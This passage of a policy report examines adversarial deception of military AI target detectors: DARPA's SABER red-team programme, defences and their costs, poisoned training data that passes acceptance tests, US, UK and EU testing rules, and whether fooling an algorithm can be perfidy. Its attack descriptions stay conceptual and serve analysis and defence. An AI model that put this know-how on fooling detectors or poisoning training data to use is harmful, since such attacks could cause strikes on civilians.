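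No SABER results appear to be public, and they may never be released. Contractors need DARPA's permission to publish, and anyone attending the exercises needs a Secret clearance. Similar work elsewhere is at least as closed. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *7th RAAINS Workshop* (2026), held in March, the session on AI red teaming was open only to people with access to a restricted category of intelligence. Secrecy keeps enemies from learning which attacks work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a programme found serious weaknesses or whether anyone fixed them.

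SABER's results would not necessarily show which defences work. DARPA told bidders that the programme "is not interested in defense", although Kitware says it will develop techniques "to protect against advanced adversarial attacks". The red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers, who are responsible for making the vehicles more robust. DARPA hopes to pass the methods on to the Pentagon's operational testing office and Cyber Command, among others.

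### What each defence can do

The main defences differ in what they assume about the enemy, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

| Defence | How it works | Main cost | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on computed attacks with correct labels | Much more computing; usually lower accuracy on ordinary images | Laboratory results; none published for a fielded weapon |
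| Certified robustness | Proves that changes within a set limit cannot alter the answer | Heavy computing; covers only the stated limit | Mathematical proof |
| Sensor fusion | Combines sensors that one trick may not fool together | Weight, power and price | Rarely tested against attacks on the fusion itself |
| Consistency checks over time | Reject changes that a real object or vehicle could not make | Delay; may reject sudden real changes | Good in principle against jumps, weak against slow drift |
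| Out-of-distribution alarms | Flag images unlike the training data | False alarms; need for a safe response | No published rates for fielded weapons |
| Rapid retraining | Adds examples of the new deception | Someone must notice it first; new data may be poisoned | Restored detection in RAND's simulated radar test |
| Human confirmation | A person checks before the weapon acts | Delay; needs a working link | Mixed, as the Patriot shootdowns show |

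*Adversarial training* first looks for the worst change δ to each training image within a limit ε, then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss L on that altered image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

If the search for δ takes ten steps, each round of training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. That would be a burden for a small drone firm that retrains often. The defence also depends on the developer guessing what kind of change the network will face. Training against faint noise doesn't prepare a network for a truck with a tarpaulin over half of it.

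*Certified robustness* replaces the search with a proof that the answer stays the same for every δ within the limit. It is the only defence in the table that comes with a guarantee. But the guarantee stops at the limit, and stripes over a whole truck go far beyond a limit set for faint noise. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is correct, so if the detector has already missed a truck in the snow, the proof covers that wrong answer too.

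Public military testing of these two methods seems to be at an early stage. ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool* describes software that the US Military Academy's robotics centre is developing with Concurrent Technologies Corporation. The software will test how well adversarial training and other safeguards protect a model from theft, which may not show how well they protect it from being fooled.

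Comparing frames over time provides information that a single picture lacks. A truck, for example, can't turn into a tree between two frames. Intel and Georgia Tech, which led one of GARD's teams, described their approach as research in "coherence techniques", according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020). Such checks would struggle with FlyTrap's umbrella, because it affected the tracker much as a person walking away would.

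An alarm for unfamiliar images works without knowledge of the attack, so it might catch a new disguise the first time it is used. It would also go off for snow, smoke and burnt-out vehicles, which are common in war. It is also hard to decide what the weapon should do when the alarm goes off. A ground vehicle can stop and wait for help, but a munition in its final dive can't. If it broke off every time something looked odd, an enemy could stop attacks with cheap paint.

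The most encouraging figure on retraining comes from RACER, whose manager, Stuart Young, told DARPA that retraining which would normally take weeks now takes a day. He was talking about new terrain rather than deliberate deception, which an adversary can change in response to an update.

Fast retraining can give an enemy a chance to poison the training data. In its SABER solicitation, DARPA warns of poisoned data that would make a model fail in one environment but still perform well on test ranges. Such a model would pass its acceptance test. A developer who has to send out an update within a day has little time to inspect the new images, so updates may have to be slower to allow for checking. DARPA says that SABER will test poisoned data pipelines, which could show how much checking is enough.

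Combining defences helps only up to a point, because each also rejects some genuine targets. If an alarm, a consistency check and a human supervisor each wrongly reject 5 percent of genuine targets, and their mistakes are independent, the combined system accepts about 86 percent of them (0.95³). An air-defence crew might find rejecting the other 14 percent unacceptable.

### Do more sensors solve the problem?

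Adding sensors is perhaps the most intuitive defence. A thermal camera may expose a truck that paint hides from an ordinary camera, but the benefit depends on what the system does when the two disagree.

Suppose an ordinary camera finds 90 percent of military vehicles and a thermal camera finds 80 percent, and each wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles. A disguise cuts the ordinary camera's detection rate to 10 percent but does not affect the thermal camera. The figures below assume the two cameras make their errors independently.

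| Illustrative rule for reporting a target | Found, no disguise | Found, with disguise | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either camera is enough | 98% | 82% | 4% |
| Both cameras must agree | 72% | 8% | 0.04% |

Under the stricter rule, the disguise only has to fool one camera to defeat the whole system, and the drone would do better with the thermal camera alone. The looser rule handles the disguise well but flags a hundred times as many civilian vehicles, and a decoy has to fool only one camera. In a network that learns how to combine its sensors, the rule is implicit in the parameters, and the developer may not know whether it is closer to the stricter or the looser one.

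Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars. Forty-one cover attacks that manipulate the raw input to a sensor, and only six cover attacks on fusion, the step where the system combines data from its sensors. Khan and colleagues found that many researchers who defeat a single sensor recommend fusion as the remedy but offer no evidence that it would stop their attack. Most of the studies rely on recorded data or simulation.

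Some of the studies in the review test fusion and find that it can fail. In one, objects misled a car's camera, lidar and radar together. In another, the false readings were consistent between camera and lidar, so comparing the two sensors gave little warning. These results show that adding sensors doesn't solve the problem, but it may still help, because fooling three sensors at once is usually harder than fooling one. In SABER's terms, fusion could leave P unchanged and still lower R by forcing the attacker to spend more time and money.

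Khan and colleagues go further and call attacks on fusion "a practical and significant threat". "Practical" is premature, because they demonstrated their attack, in which coordinated false signals create a phantom object, only in simulation. They also left out drones, which often have simpler sensors. A small attack drone with one camera has nothing to fuse for target recognition, and its maker may care more about the expense of a second sensor than about any weakness in fusion.

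In SABER's two exercises, a red team will attack a ground vehicle with up to five kinds of sensor and a drone with one or two. Any difference in the results will be hard to attribute to the number of sensors, because the vehicles also differ in their tasks, their movement and their measure of success. Attacking the same vehicle repeatedly with different sensors switched off would show the effect of the sensors more clearly.

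### Work by American allies

The allied efforts, the Dutch overlay experiment and the Ukrainian defence ministry's set of test images, evaluate only the detector, while SABER's red team has to make its deception work through a real sensor and change what a vehicle does.

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which Britain's Foreign Office commissioned, was published on 29 September and examines how attacks on military AI could affect relations between rival states. It is a policy study based on five scenarios, and RAND tested no weapons for it. Its summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, warns that governments may struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction and could wrongly blame a rival.

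Routine testing could make that mistake less likely. If an army knows that a detector misses 10 percent of trucks in fog, it has no reason to suspect enemy interference when the detector misses 12 percent on a foggy night, but a miss rate of 60 percent would call for an investigation. RAND recommends reviews to establish the cause of serious incidents, but a munition's logs may not survive the attack.

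## National rules on approval, testing and disclosure

National rules largely determine whether anyone has to measure how a military system normally performs. The best-known rule for weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version (2023) covers weapons with learned perception and those with conventional software. It is department policy rather than law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

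The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although some news reports have claimed that it does. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but another Congressional Research Service paper (2026) explains that this doesn't mean a person must control the weapon. A commander who assesses the situation and decides to launch can satisfy the rule, even if the weapon then operates by itself.

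### Which drones count as autonomous

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, rank them for the operator and steer itself into the chosen one. Most Ukrainian drones with target lock would therefore be semi-autonomous under the American rule, even if they depend heavily on learned perception.

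A specific target group must be a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks, and not just a model of tank. With an American crew flying it, the Hornet would be semi-autonomous if the crew approved each truck as a target, but autonomous if the crew approved attacks on any truck along a stretch of road.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a borderline case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The Pentagon's directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one. Learned perception makes this harder to settle, because a detector that recognises a type of tank usually can't determine whether a given tank belonged to that formation.

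The classification also depends on how the armed force intends to use the weapon. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Two drones with the same detector can therefore fall into different categories, even though a disguise that fools one would probably fool the other.

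The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or unguided munitions, so it covers neither a scout drone whose learned perception mistakes a bus for a military truck nor the ordinary shells a gun crew then fires at the bus. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would close this gap.

### Senior review and its exemptions

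Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its development formally begins and again before fielding, though many weapons are exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that testing covers possible enemy actions.

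| Kind of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a drone that homes in on a truck its operator chose | None |
| Supervised defence of bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or massed attack, aimed at objects and not people | None |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, also aimed at objects | None |
| Non-lethal and non-kinetic, used against equipment | None |
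| Other autonomous weapons, such as a drone that searches a road for trucks | Before development and before fielding |

Patriot is a defensive system, and its misclassifications in 2003 killed three allied airmen. A similar system with learned perception would probably need no senior review today. The exemptions for defensive systems are understandable, since a crew facing incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond.

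In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review, but not the separate testing requirements. A legislative provision reproduced in the AGORA database of AI law as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the secretary to give notice of such waivers. The notices would show how often the Pentagon waives the review, but not how strict the review is.

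### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The directive requires realistic testing of all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers, including those exempt from senior review. The weapons must work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure specifically includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a developer can't dismiss such a failure as the enemy's fault.

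The words "realistic and practicable" leave room for judgement. They clearly cover painted trucks and inflatable tanks, but probably not an invisible overlay like the one in the Dutch experiment, unless the enemy has a plausible way into the drone's computer. Testers have little evidence for deciding the cases in between, and DARPA created SABER to fill that gap.

The directive sets no threshold for passing its tests. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the risk of attacking something by mistake must fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a single maximum error rate would make little sense for both a missile interceptor and a drone that attacks trucks. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what a weapon had to achieve to pass.

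The number of tests limits how low an error rate testers can demonstrate. If a detector makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen civilian vehicles, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n. They need about 150 vehicles without a mistake to show that the rate is below 2 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to an enemy, because an enemy doesn't choose disguises at random. To test a detector against an adaptive adversary, a red team has to learn from each failure and try again, which takes longer than running the detector on a fixed set of images.

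The office that is supposed to check all this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would lose two-thirds of its funding under the Pentagon's latest budget request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Is a retrained detector a changed system?

After a weapon's first operational tests, further changes must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features haven't got worse. Retraining a detector almost certainly counts as such a change, because the new parameters change what the weapon recognises even if the developer hasn't altered the code.

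A more detailed requirement, for extra tests of each new or revised "operating state", could fail to cover retraining. The term suits conventional software with distinct modes for searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining a detector can leave all those modes unchanged but cause it to start mistaking buses for trucks.

Retraining usually wouldn't require a new senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review at all. An autonomous weapon needs another only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't specify whether "algorithms" includes a network's parameters.

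Even a new disguise, such as stripes on a vehicle, could count as a change in expected countermeasures. Stripes might require another review if officials approved the drone only for use against vehicles in standard colours, but not if they approved it for use against vehicles with "visual disguises" in general. The wording of approvals is not public, so outsiders can't tell which kind is more common.

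Asking three senior officials to approve every update would be impractical when the enemy can repaint its trucks every two months. But small changes can add up. If a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles when the officials approve it, and each update adds 0.3 percentage points, it will wrongly flag 5 percent after ten updates, even though no single update looks alarming. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the officials approved as well as the previous one.

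The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data. Much of the retesting can be just as quick, because a computer can run an updated detector on thousands of stored images in hours. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a rise in the false positive rate from 2 to 3 percent, testers would need about 3,800 images of civilian vehicles for each version of the detector, or fewer if they ran both versions on the same images. They would still need test flights to check whether the update works with a moving camera.

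The directive also requires monitoring after the weapon enters service, to catch changes in the surroundings, the data or the way troops use the weapon. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

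### The missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

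The Pentagon may have missed the deadline for updating its 2023 directive, or it may have issued the update without releasing it. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, and has not published that document, although it isn't classified. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest version available, and it is unknown whether its rules on testing or deception have changed.

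NSPM-11 requires the update to respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy of "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" AI. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which could easily cover recognizing a truck in unfamiliar paint. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, for publication "where appropriate". None of these passages sets an error rate or describes how to test a weapon against deception.

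The same memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations, so its policy could support either stricter testing or a shorter review. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to its safeguards, but the group's complaint is about civil liberties rather than weapons testing.

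In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it on its own. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require records of how a weapon selects targets, and a way for operators to intervene. The usefulness of that last requirement would depend largely on whether operators must still be able to intervene during jamming. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the full Senate had not begun debating its bill by late July.

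### The push for speed

The Pentagon has set firm dates for getting AI and drones to its forces faster. In a January 2026 memo, it promised an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back", KJZZ reports. The revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That is compatible with the doctrine if the Pentagon was describing only its current systems.

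On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the armed forces' scattered work on drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027 and plans to choose its first commander by 7 January.

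The team preparing the command is also supposed to develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The law firm thinks the team can already influence the services' testing priorities. The team could use that influence to fund shared test ranges and red teams, which small drone makers can't afford. But officials with a deadline have a reason to decide that a weapon has passed enough tests.

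Defences against drones already have rules meant to speed up their approval. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo ordering approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, they must grant interim or conditional approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and they must use existing test results from other parts of the government. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need.

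The memo also requires a signed explanation for every refusal. Published accounts don't mention a similar requirement for approvals, so an official who is unsure may find it easier to approve than to refuse. Before the memo, though, officials had little reason to consider the harm delay could cause, because they were more likely to be blamed for an accident with an approved weapon than for a drone attack that an unapproved weapon might have stopped.

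The memo doesn't authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or of soldiers, according to a statement reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A corrected version of 5 November removed a sentence about who would help coordinate reviews before fielding. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, could not find out why. The correction mainly removed references to one legal post, so the deletion doesn't show that the Pentagon dropped those reviews.

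Many counter-drone weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision, so they would already be exempt from the directive's senior review. The new memo speeds up several of the remaining checks. It also forbids the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk, which again raises the question of whether retraining counts as such a change. A new detector that more readily mistakes a light aircraft for an attack drone should count, but someone has to test the detector to discover that it does this.

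### Should fielding wait for adversarial testing?

The directive already requires testing before fielding, so the practical dispute is over how much testing is enough. Supporters of faster fielding argue that an imperfect weapon can be better than none. Suppose a counter-drone gun would save one life a month at a base, and testing it against deception takes a month. If the tests have a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill five people, waiting for them saves half a life on average but loses one. If the chance is 30 percent, waiting saves 1.5 lives on average and is the better choice.

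These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides need to argue about. The harm from delay is often visible, because commanders know how many drones attack their bases. The chance that a test will find a serious fault is much harder to estimate before anyone has run it. Tests are also useful only if someone acts on the results, and the Army did not fully do so with Patriot before 2003.

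A simple count of lives also does not show who bears the risk. Faster fielding mainly protects soldiers, while false positives may harm civilians and allied aircrews. A commander is responsible for the soldiers and hears from them every day, so the people most at risk from a mistake may have little influence on the decision.

Interim approval can work well when an operator has a reliable way to stop the weapon. A gun that guards a base could enter service quickly if a person must confirm each shot over a cable link, which jamming can't break. The same condition would be useless on a drone that hunts trucks beyond its operator's reach. The case for waiting is strongest for weapons that search for targets near civilians, particularly when thousands of those weapons share one model.

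### Who should know the error rates?

Directive 3000.09 doesn't require the Pentagon to disclose a weapon's error rates to the public or to allies. The main argument for secrecy is that a published rate can show an enemy which countermeasures work. If a government reveals that its detector misses 60 percent of striped trucks, the enemy will paint stripes on more of its trucks.

Other figures are less useful to an enemy. A detector's overall miss rate, such as 10 percent of trucks, doesn't tell a driver how to avoid detection. The share of civilian vehicles that a detector wrongly flags is probably safer still to publish, and it is the figure that matters most to people living near the fighting. Even so, an enemy could use it to judge whether decoys or human shields might work. Frequent updates to either figure would reveal more than a single release. If the overall miss rate jumped from 10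 to 25 percent just after Russia began painting its trucks, Russia would learn that the paint was working.

A maker that has to publish one number for its detector's performance will want to test it on easy images. Readers can learn little from that number unless they also know which kinds of vehicles, weather and disguises the test included, but those details are the most useful to an enemy.

Legislators, unlike the public, can receive classified figures. They approve the money for these weapons and can ask why a rate has changed. Sharing a figure with more people makes a leak more likely, but Congress already handles other weapons secrets. The Senate committee's bill would create a register of failures and near misses, while the House bill would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Both would help Congress learn about problems that nobody found in testing,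 but they might not record many misses, because misses often go unnoticed.

Allies have a direct interest in a weapon's error rates because their forces may be in its path. British aircrews flying near a Patriot battery in 2003 had good reason to ask how often its computer mistook aircraft for missiles. An ally that knows this rate can change its flight routes or insist on more human checks. But a partner with weaker security could lose the figures to a common enemy. One compromise is to share false-positive rates with allies in the same operation and keep the miss rates for particular disguises within the force that uses the weapon.

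A government could also publish its test methods but keep the results secret. NSPM-11 allows officials to publish standard test methods where appropriate. Outside experts could then judge whether the methods were demanding enough, but not whether any weapon had passed.

### Who pays for retraining and holds the data?

A disguise can make a detector out of date soon after an army buys it. The maker knows the model best and can usually retrain it fastest. If the maker sells to several armies, it may also use what it learns from a deception in one war to protect customers in another. But the maker may go out of business or raise its prices, and the army may become dependent on a single supplier, a problem that NSPM-11 attributes to earlier policy.

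The armed force has the combat footage that shows what the enemy is doing, and often can't share all of it. If it also has the right to modify the model, it can fix the model itself or hire another company, but it then needs its own specialists. According to the GAO report, the office that helps teach the Pentagon's staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Engineers who retrain detectors do different work, but the shortage suggests the Pentagon can't assume it will find enough of them.

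The way the army pays affects how carefully the maker works. A maker that receives a fee for each update earns more from a detector that needs frequent repairs. A fixed price that includes all updates gives it a reason to build a sturdier detector, but also to deny that a new disguise is causing problems. A contract could reduce the incentives to build a fragile detector and to deny problems by tying payment to the detector's results on images that only the army holds. The maker couldn't then train the detector on the test images, though the army would have to keep adding images of new disguises.

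The cost of updates per drone depends heavily on how many drones share a model. If each update cost $200,000 and the enemy forced six a year, the annual bill would be $1.2 million. That is $2,400 per drone for a fleet of 500 but only $24 for a fleet of 50,000, which is small even compared with the price of a cheap guidance module. Using several models reduces the risk of a shared failure, but each one needs its own updates.

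Defence bills in both chambers of the US Congress would give the government more control by making "government purpose rights" the default in contracts, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). These rights generally let the government use and modify what it has bought, and share it with other contractors for government work. Field notes that the Senate version doesn't explain how the rights would apply to subcontractors. That could be a serious gap for learned perception, because a drone maker may buy the detector from a smaller company.

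A Pentagon software policy, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, requires contracts to include enough rights and data to maintain and modify software. To retrain an object detector, an army needs the model's parameters as well as the source code, and ideally the labelled training images. Without those images, it can train the model on new examples, such as striped trucks, but can't easily check that the model still detects the other objects it was trained on.

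NSPM-11 calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially change a system that troops depend on. This would prevent a maker from quietly installing a retrained detector, whoever did the retraining. The restriction guards against poisoned or faulty updates, but it also means a drone may keep flying with a detector that its maker knows is out of date. None of these policies specifies who must pay for the update.

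### British and European rules

Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to military AI in general, not only to weapons, so it would cover the detector on an unarmed scout drone, which the American Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The publication requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for the proper use of AI. British policy also opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

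The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has much more specific rules about manipulating AI, but they don't apply to weapons. The Act requires high-risk civilian systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, and mentions poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act is also clearer than Directive 3000.09 about retraining. Changes don't require a new assessment if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

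A military version of that last rule could let developers retrain a detector within limits officials had approved beforehand, such as a maximum false-positive rate on a fixed set of civilian vehicles. The rule would work less well for disguises nobody had predicted, since a developer can't describe in advance how to respond to them.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company provides them. A company that sells the same detector for attack drones and for civilian traffic cameras would have to meet the Act's requirements for the cameras, if they counted as high-risk, but not for the drones. The preamble justifies the exclusion partly by the member states' responsibility for national security, and describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use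 of lethal force.

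## The law of armed conflict and international negotiations

The EU's AI Act leaves military AI to international law, which has no rule written for deceived neural networks. Armies have to apply general rules, mostly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not, but many of its rules also count as customary law, which binds every state.

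### What the attacking side must do

*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must also take *precautions*, which means doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

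Suppose a drone attacks a military truck parked beside a minibus. If its detector misses the minibus, the commander underestimates the civilian harm and gets the proportionality judgement wrong. If the detector mistakes the minibus for the truck, the drone attacks the minibus, and no military advantage makes a civilian vehicle a lawful target. On the most natural reading, a commander therefore can't treat expected false positives as acceptable side effects, because they are failures of distinction that precautions must prevent as far as feasible.

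Under the law, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so not every such failure is a violation. A strike on a bus that a detector labelled as a truck may be lawful if the commander had good grounds to trust the detector.

### What a commander needs to know about a detector

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, and a commander doesn't need to understand a network's parameters. But the commander must be able to predict roughly what the weapon will do in a particular place against a particular enemy, and the maker's figures alone can't establish that. The rarer military vehicles are, the larger the share of detections that are wrong, so the same software might be defensible on a supply road near the front but not on a road with mostly civilian traffic.

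The commander also needs to know which disguises the testers tried, how old the installed version is, and what the drone does if it loses its target or its link. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) writes that an attacker must take account of what the enemy will foreseeably do. Once photographs of striped Russian trucks had spread online, Ukrainian commanders could foresee that disguise. If they didn't know how their detectors handled it, they had reason to demand more confirmation before a strike.

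*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses humans as "fail-safe" actors against adversarial attacks. When a drone operates beyond radio range, a person can play this role only before launch, by limiting what the drone may search for, where and for how long.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily before returning to civilian use. A detector could recognise the bus correctly and still be wrong about whether it was a lawful target. Trucks are a harder case than tanks because civilian firms also use KamAZ trucks. A detector retrained to ignore paint and rely on shape could find more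 of the striped military trucks but also flag more civilian trucks.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Such a review works best for a weapon with fixed properties, such as a bullet. A detector's behaviour changes whenever developers retrain it, and some of its errors appear only when an enemy provokes them.

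Article 36 doesn't mention either problem. A reviewer could reasonably include deception, since a review has to consider the weapon's expected use, and armed forces should expect the enemy to interfere. If a detector works well on a test range but confuses buses with trucks when the enemy uses a certain pattern, the reviewer could limit approval to missions in which a person confirms each target.

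GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, addresses retraining more directly. It asks states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Adding striped trucks to the training images could qualify, but the draft doesn't define "significant".

### A striped truck and a false school bus

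The law also restricts the side doing the deceiving, but leaves it considerable freedom to mislead an enemy. Additional Protocol I expressly permits *ruses of war*, including camouflage, decoys and false information. A manual on air and missile warfare that Kwik cites adds false electronic, optical and acoustic means, which seems to cover adversarial patches. Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits *perfidy*, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects him or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. A standard example is faking a surrender to shoot the soldiers who accept it. Misusing the red cross is also unlawful, even if nobody dies.

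Painting stripes on a truck to fool a detector is a lawful ruse because it does not feign protected status, even if the deception targets an algorithm. A computed pattern that made the detector report nothing would be lawful for the same reason. The detector might internally label the truck as a civilian car, but the soldiers who painted it would rarely know, and Kwik notes that intent to abuse the law is harder to establish in such cases.

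Kwik also argues that false negatives create little extra risk for civilians, because they make a weapon less violent. That holds only if the operator doesn't respond by lowering the detection threshold, which would flag more civilian vehicles. Still, the operator chooses the threshold, so the attacking side has the duty to take precautions in choosing it.

Making a military truck register as a school bus is legally riskier, because civilian status brings protection. Whether it is lawful depends on who is deceived and what the truck's crew does next.

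| Illustrative case | Who is deceived | Perfidy under Article 37? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers disguise a truck as a school bus, drive up to a checkpoint and open fire | The guards | Yes, if they kill, injure or capture anyone |
| The same truck only carries supplies past a drone | The operator | No, because the deception doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone |
| A computed pattern produces the label "school bus", an operator calls off the strike, and the crew then attacks | The operator, through the software | Probably |
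| The same attack, but the drone withholds fire by itself | Only the software | Disputed |

In the second case, Kwik would still call this "simple perfidy", which he considers undesirable because it weakens trust in protected status. He is less troubled by a pattern that makes a system detect dozens of imaginary civilians on a roof and cancel its strike. His first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because it endangers no real civilians, though he accepts that others could argue the opposite.

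### Can perfidy deceive only a machine?

Kwik's 2024 article leans towards the view that deceiving an autonomous system is not perfidy. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I refers to an adversary's confidence and to leading "him to believe" something, and Kwik reads this as referring to a person. In his view, software only executes its programming. A narrow reading also makes the law more predictable, which matters because soldiers may face prosecution for perfidy and should be able to tell from the treaty what it forbids.

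He has since joined two other lawyers in defending a broader reading. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits medical identification codes. An enemy system classifies the convoy as protected and withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy releases loitering munitions, which kill people. The three lawyers consider this perfidy because the system was carrying out its owner's duty to spare medical transport and the attacker exploited that restraint.

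Their best argument is what they call a "compliance paradox". The more reliably an army's software respects ambulances, the easier it is to exploit by imitating one. If the law permitted such imitation whenever no person saw the signal, armies would have a reason to make their software ignore medical signals, and real ambulances would be in greater danger.

That argument is strongest for recognised signals, such as the convoy's codes, because real ambulances depend on them too. It is weaker for seemingly random noise that a network classifies as a medical convoy, because an army can retrain the network to reject the noise without ignoring real ambulances. White and colleagues would still call the use of such noise perfidy if the attacker deliberately caused and exploited the misclassification. Their definition also requires harm to people, so it would not cover a trick that led only to the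 destruction of uncrewed vehicles.

The requirement of intent is another limit. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* examines cyber defence agents that might learn that imitating a protected organisation works. Their operators may not have ordered or foreseen it. White and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition because perfidy has always required a person's intent.

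### Who answers for a diverted strike

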